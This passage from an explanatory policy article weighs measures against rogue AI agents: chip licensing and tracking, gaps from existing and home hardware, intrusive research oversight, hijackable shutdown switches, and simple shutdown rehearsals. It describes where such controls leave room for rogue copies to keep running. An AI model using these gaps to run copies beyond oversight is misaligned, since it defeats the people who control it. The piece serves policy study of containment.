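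Chips already in use would not need a licence. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a licence, the older chips would provide only 10% of computing power after two years. But they would still work, and rogue agents would need only a few. The controls would therefore limit the size of a rogue operation long before they could end one. The countries with access to these chips would also have to agree to require the controls, or agents could run on chips without them.

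Tracking and licensing would not cover home computers. If capable agents could run on them, governments would have to choose between tolerating some rogue copies and monitoring personal computers. Barnett and colleagues include limits on consumer hardware sales among their possible measures, but hope home computers would be exempt.

### Costs and objections

Both papers on restraining AI are by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI and delay some of its benefits. Some measures are intrusive, such as tracking where leading researchers are and who employs them. Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require even more intrusion, and might not work.

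That argument depends on how likely the danger is. If rogue agents remain rare and weak, as sceptics expect, the inspections and delays will have prevented only a nuisance. The restrictions would also affect people who had nothing to do with the problem. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. Many already rent, but a university that wanted its own machines, or a company that did not trust a cloud provider with its data, would lose the option of buying.

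Shutdown switches can also create new weaknesses. In two of RAND's exercises, participants worried about the security and civil-rights implications of building switches into many connected products. An attacker who took control of the switches could use them to cause the kind of outage the government was trying to prevent. Some participants suggested physical switches, which are harder to misuse from a distance but require someone to go to each machine.

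These objections apply much less to the simplest preparations. Governments could keep records of large chip shipments, agree with data-centre owners on how to handle an urgent request, and rehearse a shutdown with them. None of this needs a new kind of chip or gives anyone remote control over other people's computers. These steps would also help against ordinary criminals, so they would be useful even if rogue agents never became numerous. The RAND participants had no such plan, so making one seems the obvious place to start.
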